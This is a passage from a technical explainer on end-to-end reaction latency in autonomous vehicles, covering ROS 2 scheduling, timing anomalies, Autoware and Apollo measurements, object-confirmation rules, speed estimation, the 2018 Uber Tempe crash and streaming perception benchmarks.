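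This also holds when programs run at different rates, though that is less obvious because some samples are overwritten before they reach the end of the chain. The proof shows that if the data is traced from any program in the chain back to the sensor and forward to the output, the longest total delay is the same whichever program is chosen. Being able to choose the starting program saves work, because some are much easier to calculate from than others. In tests on artificial task sets based on automotive benchmarks, a good choice made the calculation up to 1,600 times faster.

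The result holds for almost any scheduling mechanism, but only after a warm-up period, which ends when data has passed through the whole chain once. It also depends on how the two quantities are defined. Some researchers stop counting data age when the last program writes its output, which leaves out the time that the output stays in use. *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures both quantities from the first program's read to the last program's write. With these definitions, the maximum reaction time in one of its examples is 50 time units and the maximum data age is 45.

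### Waiting for a processor

The 343 ms bound is only as accurate as the response times used to calculate it. When programs share a processor core, a program's response time can be several times its computing time.

Suppose a program needs 10 ms and shares a core with two others. One has higher priority and takes 5 ms every 20 ms. The other has lower priority and takes 15 ms. The programs cannot interrupt one another, as is usual for programs that share one ROS 2 scheduler. *Bridging the Gap* uses a standard formula for this situation, in which the worst-case response time is the smallest t that satisfies

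t ≥ own computing time + longest lower-priority program + computing time of all higher-priority runs that become due within t

The last term depends on t, so engineers start with a guess and repeat the calculation until t stops changing. The program's own 10 ms and the lower-priority program's 15 ms add up to 25 ms. The higher-priority program becomes due twice in that time, which adds 10 ms and brings the total to 35 ms. It still becomes due only twice within 35 ms, so t is 35 ms for a program that computes for 10 ms.

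The default scheduler in ROS 2, called an executor, can make programs wait even longer. It lists everything that is ready to run and works through the whole list before it checks again. A high-priority program that becomes ready just after the check has to wait for every program on the list, including low-priority ones. The list also holds at most one run of each program. If the executor takes 120 ms to work through its list, a program with a 50 ms timer loses at least one run, and the formula above no longer applies.

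According to Casini and colleagues, this behaviour has changed between versions of ROS 2. Timers in early versions did not have to wait for the next check, and a recent version has moved towards running programs in order of arrival. Upgrading ROS 2 can therefore change a car's reaction time even if the driving software stays the same. *Bridging the Gap* modifies a newer executor to choose the most urgent program after every run, which makes the classical formulas usable again.

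### How a faster program can slow the reaction

One might expect that making any program faster would shorten reaction times, or at least do no harm. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (April 2026) gives a counterexample with three programs on one core. If its time unit is 10 ms, the programs are:

- a sensor program that runs every 20 ms, takes 10 ms and has the highest priority
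- an unrelated program, say one that writes logs, which runs every 60 ms and takes up to 25 ms
- a planner that uses the sensor program's output, runs every 60 ms, takes 5 ms and has the lowest priority

Here a program with higher priority can interrupt the others. The table shows what happens if the logging program finishes early in the first cycle but takes its full 25 ms in the second.

| | Logging takes 25 ms | Logging takes 5 ms |
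|---|---|---|
| Logging runs at | 10–20, 30–40 and 50–55 ms | 10–15 ms |
| The planner runs at | 55–60 ms | 15–20 ms |
| Newest sample the planner uses | From 40 ms | From 0 ms |
| The planner's next result | At 120 ms | At 120 ms |
| Longest reaction time | 80 ms | 120 ms |

When logging takes 25 ms, the planner runs late and uses the sample taken at 40 ms. An event just after that sample waits 80 ms for the planner's next result, at 120 ms. If logging finishes 20 ms sooner, the planner runs earlier and uses the sample taken at 0 ms, so an event just after 0 ms has to wait until 120 ms. The car's longest reaction time therefore rises by 40 ms, to 120 ms.

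Researchers call this a timing anomaly. Because of it, engineers cannot find the longest reaction time just by testing every program at its slowest. They have to consider combinations of fast and slow runs, and there are usually too many to test.

The study's remedy is to decide in advance which run of the sensor program supplies data to each run of the planner. The planner waits for that data and uses it even if newer data has arrived. The study tested this on thousands of artificial task sets with the statistics of real car software. In chains with anomalies, the guaranteed longest reaction time fell by 9 to 12% on average and by 61% at best. The average reaction time rose by 2 to 5%. This seems a good trade for braking, but the tests covered only a single core, while a driving computer has many cores and graphics processors.

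An older and stricter remedy is logical execution time, which carmakers already use in some software. Each program reads its input at the start of a fixed interval and releases its output at the end, even if it finishes early. Data then always takes the same route, but it gets older. If each program in the three-program example held its output until the end of its period, the bound would rise from 343 to 466 ms. Wang and colleagues reduce the added delay by calculating shorter intervals that still leave each program enough time. In their tests, these intervals gave shorter delays than letting programs release their output as soon as they finished.

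### Two timers in Autoware

Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, show how much the alignment of two timers can matter. They used the Autoware reference system, a benchmark of 24 programs that exchange messages in the same structure as the Autoware driving software. Each step does only about 0.2 ms of arithmetic instead of real detection or planning.

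The researchers timed a path of ten programs from the lidar to the vehicle's controls. The planner and the program that produces the lidar data, both on this path, each run on a 100 ms timer. When lidar data reaches the planner, it has to wait for the planner's timer to fire.

They ran the benchmark 20 times for 60 seconds each, first under standard ROS 2 and then under Lingua Franca, a coordination language that runs programs in a fixed logical order. These are the latencies after the first 5 seconds of each run:

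| | Standard ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latency of each run | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
| Standard deviation within a run | 0.06 to 25.8 ms | 0.22 to 0.42 ms |
| 99th percentile, worst run | 101.7 ms | 101.7 ms |
| Longest latency | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |

Under standard ROS 2, each timer starts when its program has finished loading, so the gap between the two timers varies by chance from one launch to the next and stays roughly the same until a restart. In one run, the lidar data reached the planner just before its timer fired and hardly waited, while in another it waited most of the 100 ms. The wait also varied a lot within some runs, probably because the data arrived so close to the timer's firing that it was sometimes just early enough and sometimes just too late.

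The fixed order made the latency predictable but long. Both timers started at the same logical instant, so the lidar data always reached the planner just after its timer had fired and waited almost the full 100 ms. Lingua Franca also lets developers set the gap between timers, and firing the planner's timer a few milliseconds later would presumably have cut the latency to a few milliseconds in every run.

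The latencies in the table start when the lidar program runs. An event just after a run waits 100 ms for the next lidar data, so the longest reaction time is about 202 ms. The standard bound gives the same result for two 100 ms timers and about 2 ms of computing.

The order in which the planner received its inputs also varied under standard ROS 2. Teper and colleagues compared 15 pairs of inputs, and for three of them the usual order reversed completely from one run to another, so the same software planned with different combinations of data. Under Lingua Franca, the order was the same in all 20 runs. Order can affect safety even when the delay is short. Teper and colleagues describe earlier work on Autoware in which a car told to stop and then reverse could process the second instruction first.

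Latency under standard ROS 2 was much higher in the first 5 seconds, reaching up to 1,455 ms while the programs were still connecting to one another. Lingua Franca avoided this by starting its logical clock only when all the connections were ready. A car can also avoid it by staying parked until the software has finished starting up, but a program that crashes and restarts during a journey might cause a similar delay.

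A second experiment measured how much latency is added by making timing regular. Data took two parallel paths, each with a step that took a random 0 to 10 ms. Without added delay, the median latency was about 10 ms, with a standard deviation of 2.4 ms. Adding 25 ms of logical delay raised the median to about 27 ms but cut the standard deviation to less than 0.1 ms, and a steady delay is easier to correct by extrapolation.

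### Why some cycles take much longer

Timers cause part of the variation in delay. Computing time also changes from frame to frame, and the delay of the slowest frames is called the tail latency. Liu and colleagues traced several causes of this variation in Apollo.

Crowded scenes are the most important, because the car is slowest to react when it has the most road users to avoid. Most neural networks take about the same time for every frame, since they do the same calculations whatever the frame contains. But the later steps of grouping lidar points into objects, prediction and planning take longer when there are more objects. In heavy traffic, prediction took up to 1.5 times as long and planning 1.8 times.

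Some software also does extra work when its results are uncertain. In Apollo, a second program checks low-confidence results from the lidar network, which can add as much as 28 ms. Unusual scenes are likely to trigger this check, and they may also be the ones that require a quick reaction.

Programs also compete for memory. The cores of a processor share a small, fast memory called a cache. When one program fills it with a large image, the others must fetch their data from main memory, which takes roughly 100 nanoseconds each time. If a program does this 100,000 more times than usual, one fetch after another, it takes about 10 ms longer. Liu and colleagues ran a lidar program repeatedly on the same input and found that its delays rose with the number of these fetches.

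Programs may also have to queue for a graphics processor, because Apollo lets only one program use it at a time. Copying data to the graphics processor took 0.47 ms on average but 19 ms in the worst case, about 40 times as long.

A long chain of programs makes slow cycles more common. If each of five programs is slow in 1% of cycles, independently of the others, then about 5% of cycles contain at least one slow program. In heavy traffic, however, the programs tend to be slow in the same cycles, and their delays add up.

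Later steps slow down when the list of objects gets longer, whether or not the objects exist. An attacker could therefore delay the car's reaction to a real object by using an input that makes the detector report many false ones. Ordinary traffic caused the 1.8-fold increase in planning time, and a deliberate attack could well cause a larger one.

### Measurements of Apollo and Autoware

Liu and colleagues measured the latency of Apollo and Autoware from the arrival of lidar data to the control command. They then changed the software in three ways. When time ran short, the prediction program processed objects within 20 m first, and the planning program planned less far ahead. Programs did some work in advance, such as preparing a lane change before the car needed one. Busy programs could use idle processor cores.

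| Software | Mean before | Worst case before | Mean after | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 73.73 ms | 203.16 ms | 52.38 ms | 123.93 ms |
| Autoware | 101.73 ms | 209.61 ms | 82.77 ms | 159.1 ms |

At 14 m/s, a car travels 1.1 m in the time cut from Apollo's worst-case delay. In 329 simulated scenarios that required a fast reaction, the modified Apollo had about 93% fewer crashes than the original, and the modified Autoware had 61% fewer. The researchers chose these scenarios because delay matters in them, so the figures don't show how many crashes the changes would prevent on real roads. The modified Apollo's journeys also took about 6% longer, since it sometimes planned with less information.

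These measurements are now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 study ran Apollo 5.5 and Autoware 1.12 on a desktop computer with two graphics cards of a type launched in 2017, while a second computer simulated the road and the sensors. Apollo's mean of 74 ms for the whole chain is also hard to reconcile with the roughly 100 ms that Liu and colleagues give for planning alone, though the two figures may come from different traffic conditions.

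Saito and colleagues measured the delay from the camera's exposure, and their Sony Honda computer runs different networks on different chips, so their newer average of 296 ms doesn't mean that driving computers have become slower.

### Following a message through the software

To find out how long each step takes, engineers add trace points to the software. A trace point is a short instruction that records the time when the program reaches it, for example when the program receives a message, starts work or sends a result. Casini and colleagues describe several tools that do this for ROS 2.

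The most common tracing tool, ros2_tracing, puts trace points in the middleware, so developers don't have to change every driving program. Each trace point takes on the order of a microsecond. In tests, the tool increased the average time between sending and receiving a message by less than 15%.

A list of times for each program is not enough to work out the total delay, because engineers also need to know which output came from which input. The tools handle this differently:

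- Autoware Perf measures each step separately and combines the results statistically to estimate the total.
- CARET adds trace points that follow the flow of messages and reveal which ones never reached the end of the chain.
- TILDE sends a small tag along with each message. A program at the end of the chain collects the tags and reports late results while the car is driving.

Estimating total delay by combining the measured delays of separate steps can hide the worst cases. Autoware Perf's method treats these delays as independent, but they rise together in heavy traffic, so it probably underestimates the longest total delays. Measurements can also miss the delay caused by lost messages. If the planner never receives one of the lidar scans, the measured latency of the scans before and after it may look normal, but the car reacts 100 ms late to anything that first appeared in the missing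 scan.

Once engineers can trace a message through the system, they can split its total time into computing, communication and idle time. Suppose a trace shows 90 ms of computing, 2 ms of communication and 70 ms of idle time. A 10% faster processor would save only about 8 ms, and perhaps nothing if the data then waited longer for the next timer. Changing when the timer fires could save most of the 70 ms of idle time.

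*How Fast Is My Software?*, a 2023 study by Tobias Betz and colleagues that Casini and colleagues summarise, made this split for Autoware. The researchers connected a real driving computer to a simulated car and followed the data from the lidar through localisation to the controller. The path had 12 programs with 15 steps, three of which ran on timers. Running the timers more often reduced idle time, as long as the computer had spare capacity. Giving incoming messages priority over timers increased both idle time and total latency. The choice of communication software had little effect on communication time. Two common processor features, running two tasks on each core and varying the clock speed, increased total latency because they delayed the timers.

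A later study tested whether containers slow the software down. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so engineers can update it separately. In *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software*, Betz, Wen and colleagues (2024) split Autoware's 191 programs among eight containers. At the Technical University of Munich, they compared this version, on two types of processor, with the same software in one container and with no containers.

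The version with eight containers had a mean latency 5 to 8% lower than the version without any, although an additional layer of software might be expected to add delay. Its longest latencies were also much lower. Betz and colleagues conclude that it is hard to find the best settings for such complex software. Their result is also a good reason to measure the effect of a change rather than assume it.

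The Munich group has applied similar methods to its autonomous race car, which travels 7 m during a 100 ms delay at 70 m/s. In a 2025 study described by Casini and colleagues, researchers used an optimiser to choose how to group the car's programs, which programs could exchange data directly, and how often the timers should fire. They tested the result on the team's racing software with simulated lidar and radar. Timers can cause much of the delay, so it makes sense to treat them as part of the design.

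Test conditions can also distort the results. Kronauer and colleagues found that messages sometimes passed through ROS 2 faster when programs sent them more often, perhaps because the hardware saved energy between messages. A test with little network traffic could therefore overstate the delay, while running the test on an otherwise idle computer can understate it. When Barut and colleagues put a computer under heavy load, ROS 2 delays kept growing under ordinary Linux but stayed within limits under a real-time version of Linux.

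### Timing the whole car

Trace points record only what happens in software, so they miss the image's exposure, usually its transfer from the camera, and everything after the software sends its command. Suppose a trace shows 150 ms. If the camera took 30 ms to deliver the image, and the vehicle needs 20 ms to pass on the command and start braking, as Yu and colleagues measured on their shuttles, the true delay is 200 ms. The wait for the next image can add another 33 ms.

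Engineers can measure the reaction time of the complete car by timing it from outside. They might push a dummy pedestrian into its path and film the dummy and the car's wheels with a high-speed camera. The reaction time runs from the dummy's first movement to the first sign of braking. It includes delays from sensor exposure, computing, timers and brakes, as well as any frames the software needs to confirm that the pedestrian is real.

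| Method | What it times | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timing each program separately | Computing time | Waiting between programs, sensors and brakes |
| Tracing messages | The path through the software, including idle time | Exposure, the wait for a frame and brake response |
| Real computer with a simulated car | The software's reaction to a chosen event | Real sensors and brakes |
| Reference system with artificial work | The effect of timers and scheduling | Real computing times, sensors and brakes |
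| Filming the car from outside | The whole delay from event to braking | Which step caused the delay |

Teper and colleagues' shortest mean for the reference system, 2.8 ms, shows how short the data's wait can be when the timers line up well. A car running real detection software could not react that fast, so the reference system's results are the easiest to misread.

External tests are also slow to repeat, so they are poor at finding rare delays. If one cycle in 10,000 is dangerously slow, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A test team with a dummy pedestrian could hardly run that many in a year, but software that runs ten times a second completes 30,000 cycles in 50 minutes of driving, and a trace can record them all. A trace of a single drive can still be misleading, because the timers may line up worse after the next restart.

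## How long the car takes to decide that an object is real

Because detectors make mistakes, driving software usually waits to detect a new object, such as a pedestrian, several times before acting on it. The confirmation delay is the time from the first detection until the software treats the object as real and acts on it. Processing times don't include this delay, because every program can finish each frame promptly while the object is still unconfirmed. Liu and colleagues give the confirmation delay as one reason why end-to-end latency understates a car's reaction time.

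Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*, measured perception delays on a driverless race car. Detection took 4.5 ms for a set of seven camera images, 8.4 ms for a lidar point cloud and less than 3 ms for radar data. But when the car approached a stopped vehicle at nearly 60 m/s, its software took 150 ms after the first detection to confirm that the vehicle was real. By then the gap had shrunk from about 80 m to 69 m.

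### Confirmation rules

When a detection doesn't match any known object, the software starts a new track, a record of one object's position and movement. At first the track is tentative and isn't used for planning. The software confirms the track once enough later detections match it and deletes it if too few do.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes two common rules for deciding that a tracked object is real. One confirms a track after a set number of detections in the last few frames, such as three out of five. The other keeps a score that rises with each matching detection and falls with each miss. Some software also sets a minimum age for the track. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires five detections and at least half a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m.

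Suppose a sensor delivers 10 frames a second, and the software has an 80% chance of detecting a real pedestrian in each frame. It also has a 1% chance per frame of detecting someone at a spot where nobody is standing. If p is the chance of detection and the rule requires k detections in a row, the average number of frames until confirmation is

(1 − pᵏ) ÷ (pᵏ × (1 − p))

For three in a row, this gives 0.488 ÷ 0.1024, or about 4.8 frames. The chance that three given frames all contain the false detection is 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. The table assumes that errors in different frames are independent.

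| Detections required in a row | Average frames to confirm a real pedestrian | Average delay after the first detection | Average time between false confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | None | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 2.8 | 160 ms | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 4.8 | 350 ms | 28 hours |
| 4 | 7.2 | 600 ms | 117 days |

At 14 m/s, the car travels 4.9 m during the 350 ms delay. A rule that requires three detections in any five frames confirms an object faster, in about 3.8 frames, because one miss doesn't restart the count. But there are ten ways to place three false detections in five frames, so the chance of a false confirmation in any given set of five frames is about ten in a million.

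The delay grows quickly when an object is hard to detect. If the software detects a pedestrian in dark clothes in only half the frames, three detections in a row take 14 frames on average, or about 1.4 seconds.

Software can shorten the wait by requiring less evidence where new objects are likely to appear. *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter* (Menezes and Campbell, 2026) describes a tracker that assigns a higher probability to new objects appearing at the edges of whatever blocks the sensor's view, at the limits of that view, and in places such as pavements. In tests on KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, it started a track for about 70% of objects at least as early as each of two trackers that spread this probability more evenly.

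### Why detection errors repeat

The one-in-a-million figure is too low because real errors are not independent. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian will probably do so again 100 ms later. If each false detection has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the chance of three in a row is 1% × 50% × 50%, or one in 400.

Waiting for more frames helps with some errors more than others. *The missing link* (2021), a study of how to argue that a car's perception is safe, compares two causes of error in judging an oncoming car's position. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from frame to frame, so more frames help. More frames do little about errors caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface, which will keep occurring.

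Detectors also tend to miss an object for several frames in a row. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) give an example from KITTI in which a lidar detector loses a car for three frames, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. Suppose the software put the probability that the car exists at 99.9% before the misses, and expects to miss a real car in 5% of frames. After the three misses, its estimate falls to 11% if it treats them as independent, but only to 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist. If the software deletes the track, it loses the record of how the car was moving and has to confirm the car again when it reappears.

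An average detection rate is a poor measure of safety. A detector that misses every fifth frame and one that misses ten frames in a row out of every fifty both detect 80%, but at 10 frames per second the second leaves the car without new data on the object for a second. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not prevent any more collisions. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

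The car can confirm an object sooner if different sensors agree on it. Suppose a camera and a lidar each have the detection rates from the example, and their errors are independent. If the software requires both to detect the pedestrian in the same frame, false confirmations are as rare as when it requires two detections in a row from one sensor, but confirmation takes 1.6 frames instead of 2.8. Because a camera and a lidar work differently, their errors are probably closer to independent than the errors in two consecutive camera images. Both can still fail at once, for example in thick fog.

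### Why speed takes time to estimate

A confirmed object may still have a poor speed estimate. Cameras and most lidars measure only where an object is, so the software has to calculate its speed from the change in position. With two positions, the typical error is

speed error = √2 × position error ÷ time between the positions

The √2 comes from combining the independent errors of the two positions. If each position has a typical error of 10 cm, two measurements taken 0.1 seconds apart give a speed error of 1.4 m/s. That is about walking pace, so the software can't reliably tell whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb or walking into the road. Over 0.5 seconds, the error falls to 0.28 m/s. Using the measurements in between adds little, since fitting a straight line to six positions over the same half second reduces the error only to 0.24 m/s.

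A longer interval causes a different error when the object changes speed, because the calculation gives the average speed over the interval. For steady braking, that average is the speed the object had halfway through the interval. The table compares the two errors for a car that brakes at 8 m/s².

| Time between positions | Error from 10 cm of position noise | Error because the car is braking |
|---|---|---|
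| 0.1 s | 1.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.7 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.28 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.14 m/s | 4 m/s |

Tracking software can reduce these errors by combining measurements with a motion model, but making the estimate less noisy also makes it slower to respond to changes. In one of Malvezzi and colleagues' tests, a rival car braked abruptly while their car was overtaking it. The speed estimate was wrong by up to 5 m/s and took about 1.75 seconds to recover. *MCTrack* (2024) illustrates the danger of a late estimate with two cars 100 m apart, both travelling at 100 km/h. If the one in front slows to 60 km/h, the gap shrinks by 11 m every second, but the software treats it as constant until it detects the change.

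The software also needs an initial speed for each new object. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* calculates it from the object's first two positions, which is noisy but better than starting from zero. Malvezzi and colleagues assume that a new object is moving as fast as their own car, since racing cars usually travel at similar speeds. For the stopped vehicle, this guess was nearly 60 m/s too high. The estimate had fallen to 6.6 m/s when the software confirmed the vehicle, and was close to zero 350 ms after the first detection, when the car was one second from a collision.

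### Sensors that measure speed directly

Frequency-modulated lidar measures speed from a frequency shift, as radar does. It sends out a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls, and compares the echo with the outgoing beam. The difference in frequency depends on both the object's distance and its speed. The sensor calculates the two by comparing the difference while the beam's frequency is rising with the difference while it is falling.

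This lidar measures distance and speed for every point in a single sweep, according to *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with such sensors. That is especially useful beyond about 150 m, where a lidar may hit an object with fewer than ten points, too few to show its shape clearly.

Radar and frequency-modulated lidar measure an object's radial speed, which is how fast it is coming closer or moving away, but not its speed across the line of sight. Suppose a pedestrian 30 m ahead and 3 m to the left is walking straight across the road at 1.4 m/s. After the software subtracts the car's own movement, the radial speed is only 0.14 m/s, and it falls to zero when the pedestrian is directly in front of the car. The measured speed therefore gives the software little information about the movement that brings the pedestrian into the car's path.

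*RaMOD* (2026) describes a method for detecting moving objects with radar, which estimates a vehicle's full speed by assuming that it travels along the road. The paper notes that radial speed alone may not be enough when vehicles cross or turn. Software usually calculates sideways speed by tracking the object over time, according to *Tangential Velocity Estimation Using Near-Field Automotive Radar Model* (2025). That study instead proposes using the small change in radial speed during one observation, which is easiest to measure when the object is nearby or the observation is long.

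Measuring speed directly still helps. In a chase lasting about five minutes, Malvezzi and colleagues cut their typical speed error from 1.43 to 0.77 m/s by adding radar to the cameras and lidar. Radar suits a chase because the car in front moves mostly along the line of sight. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) also found that speed data from frequency-modulated lidar improved estimates of motion, especially along the line of sight.

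### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 20 m/s (44 mph) with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

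| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, detected by radar | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, detected by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
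| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the pause ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
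| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 107 m away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without those positions, it usually treated her as stationary, and it ignored stationary objects unless they were directly in the car's way.

When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software made a different mistake by assuming that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

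The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after the first detection. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

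Besides the pause, Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at about 14 or 15 m/s, instead of the actual 17 m/s. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 10 m/s.

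Classification and the pause together took up 5.4 of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact. A faster computer could have saved very little of that time, since even a computing delay of 296 ms, the average for the Sony Honda computer, is about a twentieth of the 5.6 seconds.

Volvo's simulations support this conclusion. The XC90 came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system detected her only within 50 m, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar had detected her, but it started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car hit her at less than 4.5 m/s in three cases and avoided her in the other 17, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

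Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators, among other factors.

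### The cost of false braking

Uber's reason for the pause, that the car might brake for a false detection, is also the main argument against requiring cars to react instantly. If a car brakes at 7 m/s² for one second because of a reflection, it loses 7 m/s. A driver following at the same initial speed who takes a second to react comes 3.5 m closer in that time, and by then is closing at 7 m/s.

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures don't show how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking.

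Rare false confirmations become common across a large fleet. In the earlier example, requiring three detections in a row leads to one false confirmation every 28 hours, so a thousand cars driving ten hours a day would have about 360 a day. Requiring a fourth detection would cut this to between three and four a day, but would add about 240 ms to the average delay in confirming a real pedestrian. A car moving at 14 m/s travels 3.4 m in that time. If the errors tend to repeat, the extra detection would prevent far fewer false confirmations.

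Menezes and Campbell found the same conflict in a simulated street scene with six pedestrians. One method they compared started new tracks wherever unexpected measurements appeared. It was faster than their own tracker in almost all of 100 trials, but the share of its tracks that were real fell sharply as false detections became more frequent.

The same trade-off applies to errors in speed and distance. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups such errors with missed objects if they make a dangerous situation look safe, and with false alarms if they make a safe one look dangerous. A car that brakes in response to its first, noisy speed estimate will sometimes brake for a pedestrian who is standing still.

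Uber's experience after the crash suggests that removing a pause need not increase false braking. The company shortened the pause in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. But it was testing at the time at no more than 11 m/s (25 mph) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about faster or more varied roads.

A car can also respond in proportion to the evidence. Suppose it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during the 350 ms it needs to confirm a pedestrian, and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 14 m/s, it stops about 1.3 m sooner than if it had waited for confirmation before braking. If the pedestrian turns out not to exist, the car has lost only 0.7 m/s of speed. But even gentle braking needs some confirmation, because a car that responded to every single detection in the example would slow down unnecessarily every 10 seconds.

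## Predicting the present from old data, and scoring how well it works

Even after a car has confirmed that a pedestrian is real, its world model shows where the pedestrian was a few tenths of a second ago. The car can extrapolate from that position to estimate where the pedestrian is now. But the tests researchers usually use to compare detectors ignore the delay, so they can't show whether the extrapolation works.

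An ordinary benchmark compares a detector's output with the true positions of the objects in the same recorded frame, however long the detector took. A detector that takes 700 ms therefore scores the same as one that gives identical answers in 7 ms. *SPARK* (2026), a study of fast detection for racing cars, notes that nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, leaves latency out of its detection scores. Published speeds are also hard to compare because researchers rarely time their detectors on identical hardware.

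### Streaming accuracy

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed scoring a detector against the state of the world at the moment an answer is needed. At regular query times, their benchmark compares the latest output the software has finished with the true state of the road at that time. The resulting score is called streaming accuracy. An old output stays in use until a new one replaces it, so its errors count again at every query.

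Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second and a detector needs 100 ms to process each one. The 100 ms is realistic, since *ADPerf* measured an average of 128 ms for Autoware's lidar detection in a simulator. The detector starts on the picture from 0 ms, finishes at 100 ms and immediately starts on the picture taken at that moment. If the system is queried at every new picture, the first result has to be used for the queries at 133, 167 and 200 ms.

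The score depends on how much the old box around an object overlaps the true one, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table assumes a stationary camera and a detector whose only error is being late.

| Query time | Age of the result | Overlap for a 4.5 m car crossing at 10 m/s | Overlap for a 0.5 m wide pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
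| 133 ms | 133 ms | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 167 ms | 167 ms | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The detector would get a perfect score under ordinary scoring, which compares each output with the image it came from. When the benchmark compares outputs with the objects' current positions and requires an overlap of at least 0.5, the detector finds the car at one query in three and never finds the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian has moved less than 30 cm. Each misplaced box counts as both a missed object and a false detection. Average precision, the usual score, is stricter because it averages over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

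### What the first streaming benchmark found

Li, Wang and Ramanan had people label objects in city driving videos at 30 frames a second, then ran existing detectors on a 2017 graphics card. Average precision is out of 100.

| Set-up | Computing time per picture | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector, scored the ordinary way | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Same detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
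| Detector fast enough for every picture, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best compromise between speed and accuracy | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| With better timing of when to start | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| With tracking and forecasting as well | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Same, with a slower and more accurate detector | 93 ms | 17.8 |

These scores are out of date because detectors and graphics cards have improved a great deal, but the pattern is still useful. The detector that kept up with the camera, as engineers often require, scored no better than the one that took 700 ms. To run that fast, it had to work on images shrunk to a fifth of their full width and height, and it missed too much.

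The oddest result is that the software gained accuracy by sometimes waiting for a new picture instead of starting on the latest one available. Suppose a detector needs 60 ms per picture. When it finishes its first picture, at 60 ms, the newest one available was taken at 33 ms. If it starts on that picture at once, the result arrives at 120 ms and is 87 ms old. If it waits 7 ms for the next picture, the result arrives at 127 ms and is only 60 ms old. Over a long run, waiting lowers the average age of the results at the query times from 107 to 83 ms.

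Each time the detector finishes, some time has passed since the most recent picture was taken. The detector waits before starting again if an immediate start would make that gap shorter at its next finish. For example, it waits if it has just finished 27 ms after a picture and would next finish 20 ms after a later one.

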